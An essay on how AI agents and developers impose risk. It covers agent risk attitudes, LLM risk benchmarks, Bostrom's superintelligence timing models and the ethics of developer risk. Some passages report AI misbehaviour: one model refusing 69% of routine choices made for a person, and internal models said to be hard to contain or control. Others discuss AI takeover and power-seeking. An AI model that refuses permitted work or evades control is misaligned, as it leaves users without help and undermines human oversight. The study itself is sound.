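AI developers also decide how much risk their products take in other people's affairs. An AI agent, a program that can carry out a task with little supervision, may pick investments, settle a legal claim or steer a car. These tasks all involve risk, and the developer has often decided how the agent will handle that risk before anyone uses it. The developer faces the same question as the brother choosing for his unconscious sister, but may answer it for millions of people with one design decision.

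### One choice or ten thousand

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma treats AI agents as moral proxies, which decide on behalf of humans because they can't yet bear moral responsibility. The moral proxy problem is the question of which humans a given agent stands in for. A self-driving car might stand in for its owner, who would otherwise have been driving, or for someone who controls many cars at once, such as the manufacturer or a regulator acting for society.

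In one of Thoma's cases, an automated rescue centre can send a team to an accident where it is certain to save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three. Many human coordinators would save the one, and Thoma finds this neither irrational nor immoral. But a designer who programs the centre for 100 such emergencies can expect to save 150 people by always taking the gamble. Always choosing the safe option would save 100, and the chance that the gambles would save fewer than that is below 0.5%.

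Engineers usually design agents to maximise their average score on some measure of success. Thoma points out that this makes an agent risk-neutral about whatever is being measured, so engineers who use this standard method tacitly adopt the manufacturer's or society's perspective. An agent that stood in for its user would need a setting for how cautious to be, or at least a good guess about how cautious the user is.

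The two perspectives can also conflict over money. Suppose 10,000 people each use a copy of the same agent to pursue a compensation claim. The agent can accept a guaranteed $1,000 settlement, or go to court with a 60% chance of $2,000 and a 40% chance of nothing. Going to court yields $1,200 on average. But a user who values every dollar equally and has the risk function $r(p) = p^{2.5}$ values going to court at only about $558, so an agent that acts purely for her should settle.

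If the 10,000 results are independent, the total from going to court has this average and standard deviation, in dollars:

$$10{,}000 \times 1{,}200 = 12{,}000{,}000 \qquad\qquad 2{,}000 \times \sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 98{,}000$$

Settling every claim brings in $10 million, about 20 standard deviations below that average. Going to court is therefore almost certain to bring in more, so even a very cautious maker who cared about the total would choose it.

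However, about 4,000 users would get nothing, and the extra money would go to the others. A cautious user who lost could fairly complain that her agent took a risk she would have refused, in order to raise a total she has no share in. If the users had agreed to divide the winnings equally, each would get close to $1,200, and even she would want to go to court. Arrow and Lind's argument also depends on people sharing the result. Without such an agreement, the total seems a poor reason to override her preference.

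The rescue centre is different because the coordinator is being cautious with other people's lives. As with the patients in Zhao's example, the neutral policy gives everyone who might need rescuing a better chance of surviving. Someone equally likely to be any of the four victims would have a 37.5% chance instead of 25%.

In Thoma's other, similar case, a self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing a pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Over 100,000 such situations, always staying in lane would kill about 300 people, and always changing lanes would kill about 200. The car's owner may prefer to rule out killing two people at once, but it's hard to see why about 100 more people should die to satisfy that preference.

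Thoma doesn't settle the general question and sees a problem with either answer. It seems unfair to blame an owner for a decision that makes sense only as part of a policy for thousands of cars. It also seems unfair to blame designers for the extra deaths if they built in the caution that owners wanted. This makes it harder to say, as many writers on AI ethics do, that users and designers simply share responsibility for what an agent does.

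### When every copy makes the same mistake

Thoma's argument for neutrality assumes that the agents' results are independent, but the results of copies of one program can easily be correlated. Suppose all 10,000 agents rely on the same legal argument, which a higher court may reject. In the table below, each claim still has a 60% chance of success overall, so the average total is always $12 million. The last column shows what going to court is worth to a maker who cares about the total and has $r(p) = p^{2.5}$.

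| Chance that the shared argument fails | Chance of winning each claim otherwise | Chance of a lower total than from settling | Value to a cautious maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | practically 0% | $11.9 million |
| 10% | 67% | 10% | $10.2 million |
| 25% | 80% | 25% | $7.8 million |
| 40% | 100% | 40% | $5.6 million |

Once the chance of a shared failure is much above 10%, the cautious maker should settle every claim for $10 million. More users wouldn't help, since a shared failure would be just as likely with a million claims. A neutral maker would still go to court in every row, but this would no longer be almost certain to turn out better.

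The maker may also struggle to tell which row applies. A record of winning 60% of past claims doesn't show whether the losses were unrelated or whether a single ruling could soon overturn all the wins. Likewise, a software update for self-driving cars may contain a flaw that goes unnoticed until the first snow of winter. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) notes that fast, numerous and correlated automated systems have already had unpredictable effects, such as sudden crashes in markets dominated by high-speed trading.

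### A proxy or a tool with limits

Clatterbuck and her co-authors, whose work OpenAI funded, describe two ways to design an agent's attitude to risk. A *proxy agent* represents its user and copies the user's attitude, as someone might expect of an assistant who answers email in their name. The developer of an *off-the-shelf tool* fixes or limits its attitude, and the user chooses from a menu. Other designs fall in between, such as an agent that follows the user's attitude but refuses to go beyond certain limits.

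The proposed tool is modelled on the short list of portfolios that an investment firm offers ordinary savers. In one such list, $10,000 invested in 1970 would have grown to about $390,000 by 2014 in the conservative portfolio and $892,000 in the aggressive one, with maximum losses of 14% and 44%. A saver can understand that choice without knowing any decision theory. The developer of an AI travel agent could similarly publish how often users of each version miss flights and how long they wait in airports.

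Clatterbuck and colleagues lean towards treating an AI agent as a tool, partly because it also affects people who never chose to use it. Suppose a passenger is extremely cautious about being late. A self-driving car that adopted her attitude might drive 30 miles an hour over the speed limit to give her the best chance of arriving on time, which would endanger everyone else on the road. Even if the developer owes her something like a fiduciary's loyalty, it owes those other people reasonable care, so it can't leave the car's attitude to risk entirely to her.

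Some effects on third parties are less direct. In parts of Chicago, traffic can move 20 miles an hour over the limit, and cautious drivers have to keep up because driving much slower is dangerous. Clatterbuck and her co-authors worry that large numbers of bold, fast agents could put similar pressure on cautious people in markets, for example by bidding up prices. No single user's choice of setting would cause this, which is another reason for someone to consider all users' settings together.

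Asking the user to approve each risky step avoids these problems only if she has time to think and knows what she is approving. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before it hit and killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors charged only the test driver, although Uber had disabled an automatic braking system that investigators thought would probably have prevented the crash. An agent that asks for permission just before an irreversible payment could likewise protect its developer from liability without giving the user a real choice.

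The developer still has to choose a default for users whose attitudes it doesn't know. Clatterbuck and her co-authors doubt that this should be Buchak's cautious default. Like Thoma, they point out that too much caution can make someone miss a good result, and they add that treating such a miss as less serious than a loss already assumes a good deal of caution. They think the right default depends partly on the developer's own attitude to risk. But the developer is also choosing for other people, so its attitude needs as much justification as the brother's did.

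### Finding out how cautious a user is

A proxy agent needs to learn its user's attitude to risk. Economists often ask people to choose among imaginary lotteries, and these choices suit a common method of training AI, in which a program learns from a person's ratings of different options. Clatterbuck and her co-authors advise against relying on such choices. The economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury found that people were more cautious when the money was real, and that raising the stakes made them more cautious only then. Different lottery tests can also rank the same two people differently by how cautious they are, so an agent could misjudge its user because its developer picked the wrong test.

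People's actual choices are better evidence. An investment agent could study a user's past trades, which are the same kind of decision it will make for her. However, trading records don't show which alternatives she considered, and she may want an agent because she thinks she has been choosing badly.

Simple questions also work well. Thomas Dohmen and colleagues asked about 22,000 Germans how willing they were to take risks, and the answers predicted how people behaved in experiments with real money. People's answers about different areas of life, such as health, driving and finance, correlated at about 0.5. A general answer is therefore a reasonable starting point, but it can be badly wrong for someone who is relaxed about catching planes and anxious about her pension.

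An experiment in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) supports this view of questions and lotteries. In it, 254 people described two risky dilemmas from their own lives, such as whether to retrain for a new career, and then compared advice from a bolder and a more cautious language model. Those who described themselves in a 30-question survey as more willing to take risks tended to prefer the bolder advice. Their choices among lotteries didn't predict which advice they preferred, even though some participants received real money based on those choices. So paying real money may not be enough to make lottery choices predict which advice people prefer, at least when the prize is only $10.

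Clatterbuck and her co-authors suggest that an agent first ask the user to rate her willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. The agent would then assign her one of five profiles and adjust that profile for each area of life. For an international flight, an agent using the most cautious profile would get her to the airport six hours early, the middle one three hours and the boldest one hour. After a bad result, the agent could tell her that the result had a 20% chance of happening and ask whether she still wants to take risks like that.

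It may still be unclear which of a person's attitudes the agent should follow. She may prefer the safe option in each investment and also be anxious to avoid poverty in retirement. An agent that learned from her reaction to each investment would probably keep her money in safe assets, which over 40 years is very likely to leave her with less than riskier investments would. She receives the combined gains and losses herself, so the argument for taking more risk is much stronger here than it was for the 10,000 claims.

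### What current models do

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, tested nine language models on gambles in "tokens", points with no stated value. One test had each model choose between a gamble worth 10 tokens on average and various sure amounts, to find the sure amount it treated as equally good. The sure amounts rose in whole tokens, so a risk-neutral model, which takes a sure 10 but not a sure 9, scores about 9.5. Some prompts told the model that it was choosing for itself, and others told it to choose for a person or another AI by estimating what they would want.

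| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |

Five of the nine models distinguished between recipients, and all five were most cautious when choosing for a person. This caution seems to reflect an assumption that people dislike risk, whereas people tend to expect others to be bolder than themselves. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) found that two older models, ChatGPT 4o and o1-mini, simulated survey respondents as more cautious than the real ones were. But even Kimi K3 is far less cautious than Buchak's default. Someone who gives the better half of the possibilities a weight of 1/6 would take any sure amount above about 3.3 tokens over the gamble.

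The figures for Claude Opus 5 call for some caution. Its choices for a person and for itself differed by 1.1 tokens, but in a separate test its score moved by up to 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw all the sure amounts together or one at a time.

As a separate safety measure, Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AIs to be cautious with their own resources. The AIs would learn to value each extra unit of resources less than the one before, so that an AI with bad goals would prefer a small, reliable payment to a risky attempt to seize power.

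The leading models became more cautious with money as the stakes rose. Mikaelson and colleagues offered them an even chance of winning half or one and a half times some amount. When that amount was $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol gave up about 8% of it for certainty, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 about 15%, and Claude Sonnet 5 about 24%. Someone with a logarithmic utility function and no other wealth would give up about 13%, even if she were risk-neutral about value itself. So GPT-5.6 Sol would take some gambles that are bad even for users like her.

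In most of the model families tested, the newer models are closer to risk-neutral than the older ones. Older models could usually calculate the average too, but they more often let details of the situation outweigh it. Among choices that maximised the average, the share in which OpenAI's model ignored the situation altogether rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. A model that ignores the situation is easier to predict, but it may miss facts that would lead a good human representative to be careful.

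Claude Opus 5 was the main exception. In one scenario, it managed a pension fund for teachers and could choose either a certain return of about 6% a year or an even chance of 12% or 2%. In a published example, it chose the certain return, explaining that the fund had fixed pensions to pay and that the teachers hadn't agreed to the gamble. A trustee might reason similarly, though a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice. Its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer 69% of the time when choosing tokens for a person, and refusing can be the riskiest response when a user needs a decision that day.

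These results don't show that a model will be equally cautious in ordinary use. Fish and colleagues tested 54 models and kept the 29 whose answers were competent and consistent enough. They found that a model's choices among lotteries didn't predict how risky its advice was on people's real dilemmas, but its answers to surveys designed for humans did. When prizes were small, many models treated the lotteries as arithmetic problems and chose the option with the higher average payoff. Some of the risk neutrality that Mikaelson and colleagues measured may therefore come from models treating lotteries as arithmetic, although models were often risk-neutral in the study's realistic scenarios too.

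Fish and colleagues also checked whether the models' advice depended on the user's attitude to risk. They analysed about 44,000 responses that the models gave to dilemmas from the 254 people, without having seen those people's survey answers. Each extra point in a model's average on the seven-point survey raised the chance that it would recommend the riskier option by about 5 percentage points. Each extra point in the user's average raised it by about 3, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from no effect. The two estimates are too close to show that the model's attitude matters more, but there is little sign that models pick up a user's attitude from how she describes her problem.

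Developers could probably do better by telling the model how cautious the user is, since experiments in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) suggest ways to steer models' attitudes to risk. Developers would also need to check that the model estimates danger correctly. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) measures a model's estimate of a situation's risk separately from its decision. A model that overestimates the chance of a crash will seem too cautious to its user even if it matches her attitude to risk exactly, and making it bolder would hide the error without correcting it.

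## Whether people alive today would accept a high risk from AI for earlier benefits

A developer can give each user an AI agent that matches the user's attitude to risk. But the developer can't adjust the risk of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) for each person, because it might kill or benefit everyone. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that even a high risk may be worth taking for people alive today, since superintelligence might cure the diseases that will otherwise kill them.

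Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to develop superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. The patient may die on the operating table. Without the operation, however, his small daily risk of a fatal heart attack keeps adding up, and a successful operation would give him many more years in better health. Bostrom rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, while people who refuse superintelligence will still die, as about 170,000 do every day.

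For this argument, Bostrom takes a person-affecting view that counts only the interests of people who exist now, and he leaves the loss of all later generations for separate work. He also says that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

### Why the limit is 97%

The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would let doctors keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence has a probability $x$ of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

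$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x < 1-\frac{40}{1400}\approx 97\%$$

If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If each year after the launch were twice as good as a year now, the two limits would rise to about 99% and 67%.

### When to launch

These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. People could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Suppose that safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe, $p$, at a steady rate $r$. Waiting a little longer then lowers the risk by about $rp$ per year, but people die at a rate of $m_0 = 1/40$ per year while they wait. After a successful launch they would die at a rate of only $m_1 = 1/1400$. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

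$$p^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}$$

If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, $r$ is about 0.105 and people should launch once the risk falls to $p^*$, about 19%. Starting from a 50% risk, that takes 9.4 years, during which about a fifth of the people alive today die. If safety work removes only 1% a year, $p^*$ is 69%, so people facing a 50% risk should launch immediately. If it removes 50% a year, they should wait until the risk is about 3%, which takes less than four years. Waits are longest when the initial risk is high and progress is fairly slow.

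Bostrom then adds three refinements. The table gives the best waiting times when progress is 10% a year, from the forum edition of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Each row keeps the assumptions of the row above.

| Assumptions | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years count 3% less for each year of delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
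| Life is twice as good after the launch | no wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years add less and less utility | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting changes the dates only moderately, but it strongly affects the choice between now and never. At 3% a year, the 40 years are worth about 18 present years and the 1,400 are worth about 33, so the limit falls from 97% to 44%. Doubling the quality of life after the launch raises it to 72%. Applying the concave utility function $u(x) = x^{0.74}/0.74$ then lowers it to 61%. The function's curvature of 0.26 is typical of estimates in health economics.

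In a more detailed model, safety work speeds up once AGI exists, because researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. It is then often best to reach AGI quickly and pause before deploying it widely, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose that AGI is five years away, that launching it today would carry a 50% risk, and that safety work removes 5% of the risk each year until AGI arrives. The best pause is then 1.3 years. If developers could build AGI immediately, they should do so and then pause for the same 1.3 years.

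A pause is also more useful if developers can test the system and act on the results. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. But Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could push development into secret or military projects, or turn into a permanent ban.

### What a very cautious person would accept

Bostrom describes his concave utility function, which gives each additional year of life less value, as a form of risk aversion. But someone might value every year equally and still refuse a gamble that would raise her life expectancy.

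Buchak's theory can represent her. The risk function $r(p) = p^{2.585}$ gives the better half of the possibilities a weight of 1/6, Buchak's rough limit of reasonable caution. If the launch fails, this person gets nothing, and she has a chance of $1-x$ of getting 1,400 years. If we treat the 40 years as certain, she accepts the launch when

$$(1-x)^{2.585}\times 1400 > 40, \qquad\text{so}\qquad 1-x > \Big(\frac{40}{1400}\Big)^{1/2.585}\approx 0.25$$

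She therefore accepts a risk of up to about 75%. If the launch would give her only 60 years, she needs a chance of success above $(40/60)^{1/2.585}$, or about 0.85, so she accepts a risk of only up to about 15%. The next table compares her with other people, assuming no discounting and no improvement in their lives.

| Person | Limit with 1,400 years to gain | Limit with 60 years to gain |
|---|---|---|
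| Risk-neutral, values every year equally | 97% | 33% |
| Utility with a curvature of 0.26 | 93% | 26% |
| Buchak's limit of reasonable caution | 75% | 15% |
| Buchak's limit and the curved utility | 64% | 11% |

This calculation leaves out a good deal, including that the 40 and 1,400 years are averages and some people would die much sooner either way. If the yearly risk of death is constant both before and after the launch, a cautious person reduces the value of both lifespans by the same factor, and her limit stays at 75%. If she is sure of her 40 years but the length of the longer life is uncertain, her limit falls to about 64%. Discounting future years has a larger effect. If she treats the discounted values of 18 and 33 years as certain, her limit is only about 20%.

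Her limit also depends on what would happen without superintelligence. Forum critics objected that ordinary medicine might greatly extend people's lives anyway. If ordinary medicine had an even chance of giving her the same 1,400 years, the neutral limit would drop from 97% to 49% and the cautious limit from 75% to 47%. Bostrom agrees that better medicine would be a reason to wait longer, although he thinks progress against ageing has been slow. In one of his scenarios, AGI already exists and launching it carries an initial risk of 50%. The best pause is 1.3 years at today's death rates, but 6.3 years if medicine has already cut them to one in 1,400 a year. Lowering the discount rate from 3% to 1.5% lengthens that second pause to almost 15 years.

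### Wealth or longer life?

Superintelligence might also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) asks how large a risk of extinction this wealth would justify. He considers a society that values the welfare of everyone alive at each time, including people born later. The answer depends on $\gamma$, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value as consumption rises. When $\gamma = 1$, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When $\gamma$ is 2 or 3, utility has a ceiling, and people in rich countries are already fairly close to it.

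In the model, AI either raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year or immediately makes consumption infinite. It may also cut the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest one-time risk of extinction that society should accept.

| $\gamma$ | Faster growth | Infinite consumption | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
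| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If extra consumption loses value quickly, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer lives justify a much larger risk because, as Jones puts it, they are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. The high limits on acceptable risk in Bostrom's models therefore depend mostly on the prospect of living far longer. Someone who expects superintelligence to make her rich but not to extend her life much has little reason to accept even a 10% risk, unless she values extra consumption unusually highly. Bostrom's curvature of 0.26 isn't comparable with $\gamma$, because it describes how fast extra years of life, rather than extra consumption, lose value.

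### From a longer expected life to acceptance

A rational person might refuse the risk even if taking it would raise their life expectancy. Bostrom himself observes that few people would take an even chance of doubling their remaining lifespan or dying immediately. A risk-neutral person who values every year equally would be indifferent to that gamble. To double their remaining lifespan, someone with Bostrom's curved utility would accept up to a 40% risk of death, and someone at Buchak's limit would accept up to about 24%.

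Many people would probably refuse much smaller risks. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström imagines asking the average person how high a risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 she would accept in order to live to 1,000. He expects her to call the question crazy rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He doesn't cite a survey, but his guess seems plausible.

A reasonable degree of caution can't by itself explain such a refusal. To reject a 1% risk of death in exchange for living 1,400 years instead of 40, a person who values every year equally would need a risk function with an exponent of about 354. She would give the better half of the possibilities almost no weight, which is far beyond anything Buchak would call reasonable. She more likely doubts that she would get the extra years, doesn't much want to live for centuries, or cares about things that the calculation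 leaves out. She may also fear outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude, which some forum critics thought more likely than Bostrom allows.

It would be paternalistic to tell someone who refuses the risk that she has misunderstood her own interests. Häggström says he isn't against all paternalism, but he objects to exposing people to a 95% chance of death for their own good, to give them a chance at longer lives. Bostrom's models estimate how her life expectancy would change, but they can't show that she should care about life expectancy so much more than about everything else.

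### Is refusing the cautious choice?

Everyone who refuses superintelligence will die eventually, so caution does not always favour refusing it. How safe refusal is depends on how long a person has left. Someone who would otherwise live for one more year could be as cautious as Buchak allows and still accept a 94% risk for the chance of 1,400 years. Like the vulnerable people Hecht discusses, she has little to lose. Bostrom compares the choice to surgery for a heart patient who expects to live only several more months. The average person has 40 years to lose, so this analogy makes the choice look easier than it is. A closer comparison would be a healthy person in her thirties considering an operation that may kill her now but would stop her from ageing.

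Waiting isn't clearly the cautious option either, because a person who dies while waiting misses the long life just as surely as one who dies at the launch. In the first timing model, with an initial risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, a risk-neutral person waits 9.4 years and someone with Buchak's cautious risk function waits about 9.5. The dates are so close because both people have so much to gain that they mainly want to maximise their chance of surviving until after a successful launch. Greater caution makes someone less willing to launch now if the alternative is never launching, but it hardly changes the date she would choose if she can wait.

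This agreement depends on everyone facing the same yearly risk of death, but old people are much more likely to die while they wait.

### Conflict between old and young

With the same initial risk and rate of progress, someone with 8 years left to live should launch immediately, because her $p^*$ is 54%. Someone with 70 years left has a $p^*$ of only 11%, so she should wait 14 years. She could probably wait even longer, because the formula spreads her risk of death evenly over her life, whereas few children die in the next two decades.

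People who are poor or ill are also more willing to gamble, because they have less to lose and more to gain. Jones finds a similar conflict between rich and poor. When people consume little, extra consumption is worth more to them relative to an extra year of life, so poor people should accept more risk than rich people with the same utility function.

Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off shortens the best wait for safer AI. The old and the sick can't wait long for the risk to fall, and they are badly off if we judge people by how many years they have left. He also considers judging people by the total length of their lives. On that measure, the young in rich countries tend to be better off than their parents because they will benefit from more decades of medical progress. Their interest in waiting therefore gets less weight.

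Bostrom rejects the view that people have had a full life by about 70 and gain little from living longer, partly because old age would no longer bring illness and loneliness. If that view were right, it would favour the young, and the best length of time to wait would be considerably longer. He cites the study by Tsevat and colleagues, in which most hospital patients over 80 would give up very little time for better health. This is good evidence that old people value their remaining years, but it doesn't show how much risk they would take to gain centuries.

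The argument from priority also has a gap, because Bostrom decides who is worse off by how people would fare without superintelligence, whereas prioritarians usually care about how people actually end up. A 10-year-old killed by a failed launch would have had 70 fewer years of life than an 80-year-old killed by it. Judged by total lifespan, the children killed by a failed launch are among the worst-off people in any of the possible outcomes. Giving them priority is a reason to wait until the risk is lower, and it could outweigh Bostrom's reasons for haste.

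### Children and the survival of humanity

People also care about each other. An old woman may want a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who have time to wait. Bostrom replies that the grandchildren may want an earlier one for her sake, so these concerns could roughly cancel out.

They don't cancel out if people also care about what happens after everyone now alive is dead. Häggström cares about future generations, but the models leave out this preference even though he is alive today. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit similarly objected that existing people want their children to live and humanity to survive, so a person-affecting view that counts only their own welfare leaves out much of what matters to them. Another critic argued that nearly any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone went on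 to live a happy life.

Bostrom answered that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to caring equally about everyone who might ever live, since they spend little on preventing climate change and leave large debts to later generations. A commenter who agreed with him pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey in which people, when asked directly, did not judge human extinction uniquely bad.

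But the best date can change even for someone who doesn't care equally about all possible people. Suppose she values humanity's survival as much as her own 1,400 years of life, and nothing else threatens humanity in the meantime. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, she should wait about 17 years instead of 9.4, until the risk is about 8%. If she values humanity's survival ten times as much as her own long life, she should wait about 39 years, although she will probably be dead by then. Disagreement about timing may therefore come mostly from how much people care about humanity's future, and less from their attitudes to risk.

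The same concern explains why many people would distinguish between two disasters that the models treat alike. Bostrom notes that we can read the risk of catastrophe as the expected share of the population that dies. A 97% chance that everyone dies then equals the certain death of a random 97% of people. One critic pointed out that most people would be horrified by a plan to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, even though that plan would at least leave survivors to continue the species. Jones also treats the two risks alike and acknowledges that many people wouldn't, which could lower his limits.

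Bostrom replied that the model is meant to show only that a launch would raise life expectancy at any risk below 97%, not that a risk that high is acceptable. However, his paper lists the figure in a table titled "Acceptable AI-risk". He added that deliberately killing people chosen by lottery may be worse than allowing technology to progress, and that egalitarians could object to the unequal results. These are good reasons to reject the lottery, but they don't address the point about survivors, so someone who wants humanity to continue still has a reason to fear the shared risk more than the lottery.

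Häggström also complains that Bostrom's stated limits work as a "deniability clause", because they let him present an alarming conclusion and then say that it merely follows from a view he was exploring. Bostrom replied to similar complaints on the forum by saying that he doesn't regard the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more complex morality, so it is worth finding out what it implies. That is a reasonable defence of the models, but Bostrom sometimes drops the qualification in the paper. For instance, he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence, which is true only if the patient's own life is all that is at stake.

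Finally, Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. On the forum, Bostrom answered that a heart patient presumably makes the final decision about his own operation, and that an analysis of the risks can help him make it. Even if most people would accept the gamble, that might not give a developer the right to proceed.

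## By what right AI developers impose risk on everyone

A surgeon who is sure that a patient would accept an operation still has to ask him. AI developers haven't asked most of the people they endanger, and their critics make an argument with three premises:

1. Developers expose everyone to a risk of death that they themselves consider substantial.
2. Most of the people exposed haven't agreed to it.
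3. Nothing else authorises developers to impose it.

If all three are true, and if imposing such a risk requires agreement or some other authority, developers have no right to continue. Jacob Coxon, who resigned as a researcher at Anthropic in September 2026, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The argument could succeed even if Bostrom is right that the gamble would lengthen people's lives on average.

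### How dangerous developers think AI is

Several people who run or oversee AI companies, or lead their safety research, have given numerical estimates of the danger. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports estimates by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Elon Musk. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes an estimate that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, posted on X. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) reports two estimates that Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave in a public lecture.

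| Who | When | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | September 2025 | 25% that AI goes "really, really badly" |
| Musk | by September 2025 | as high as 20% that AI destroys humanity |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | over 10% that AI kills everyone within a decade |
| Christiano | November 2026 | about 50% for an AI takeover if companies build as fast as they can; perhaps 20% that within a year AI leaves people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally |

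These figures measure different things, and Amodei's could include disasters that most people survive. Anthropic has also warned potential investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to a leaked prospectus reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Investors can choose not to buy shares, but they and everyone else will still bear the risk.

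Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is more sceptical about the numbers. According to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026), he called even a 10% risk of extinction by the end of the decade unacceptable, but said he didn't know how anyone could make such an estimate. Shendruk also objects that no data support these percentages. The objection is fair, but it does little to justify developers in imposing the risk. A man who believes that one chamber in ten of his revolver is loaded wrongs the person he fires at, even if he has poor evidence for the figure. A developer who thinks nobody can estimate the risk also can't reassure people that it is small.

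A better objection is that these estimates cover the danger from all developers' AI combined. If the total risk of extinction is 10% and one company is responsible for a tenth of it, that company imposes a 1% risk. With 8 billion people alive, this still amounts to 80 million deaths on average.

Many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a November Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. The sources said these models were difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI said it has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it may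 hold back even if that hurts the company, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

Mills's sources are anonymous, and a model that is hard to control won't necessarily kill anyone. But the Hugging Face break-in showed that a developer can endanger outsiders before it releases anything, and people can't protect themselves by refusing to use its products.

### If rivals would build it anyway

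A company may say that it imposes no extra risk because others would build the same technology less carefully. In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei gave a related reason for founding Anthropic, saying that if AI was going to matter so much, "we really needed to do a good job of building it". Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models describes the company's strategy as a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers focused on safety should be at the frontier.

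It can be a good defence that others would otherwise impose a greater risk. Suppose some strangers are about to play Russian roulette on B, and A can't stop them but can take their place with a gun that holds fewer bullets. B is safer if A does so, and might well thank him. Now suppose rivals would build superintelligence with a 20% risk of catastrophe, and a careful company would build it with a 10% risk. If the careful company has an even chance of getting there first, joining the race lowers the overall risk from 20% to 15%.

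But the careful company's entry may also make every developer hurry. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, warn that developers in a race may spend less on safety research and be less willing to accept delays while they test methods of control. In this example, the careful company's entry makes people less safe if it raises every company's risk, including its own, by more than a third. If it raised every company's risk by half, the overall risk would be 22.5%.

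The defence also assumes that the company can't persuade its rivals to slow down. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay asking the industry to improve models more slowly. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world “should accept some harm from AI”* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman backed the call the same day. If both of them mean it, neither of their companies can use the other as its reason for going fast, though each can still point to other developers, including those in China. A company that relies on this defence should therefore work hard for an agreement that would make the defence unnecessary. It also has to be safer in practice than its rivals, and it should be ready to use any lead it gains to do more safety work.

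### Benefits for people whom nobody asked

Altman told Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. He wouldn't give up those benefits for a promise of no hacks, scams or misuse. But he also said the world shouldn't accept the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control, so his defence doesn't cover the risk that critics object to most.

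Someone could extend the defence to that risk by pointing to how much the poorest people might gain. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, 5% of it would give everyone an income of $40,000 a year. A person in a poor country could gain far more from this than a well-off engineer in California.

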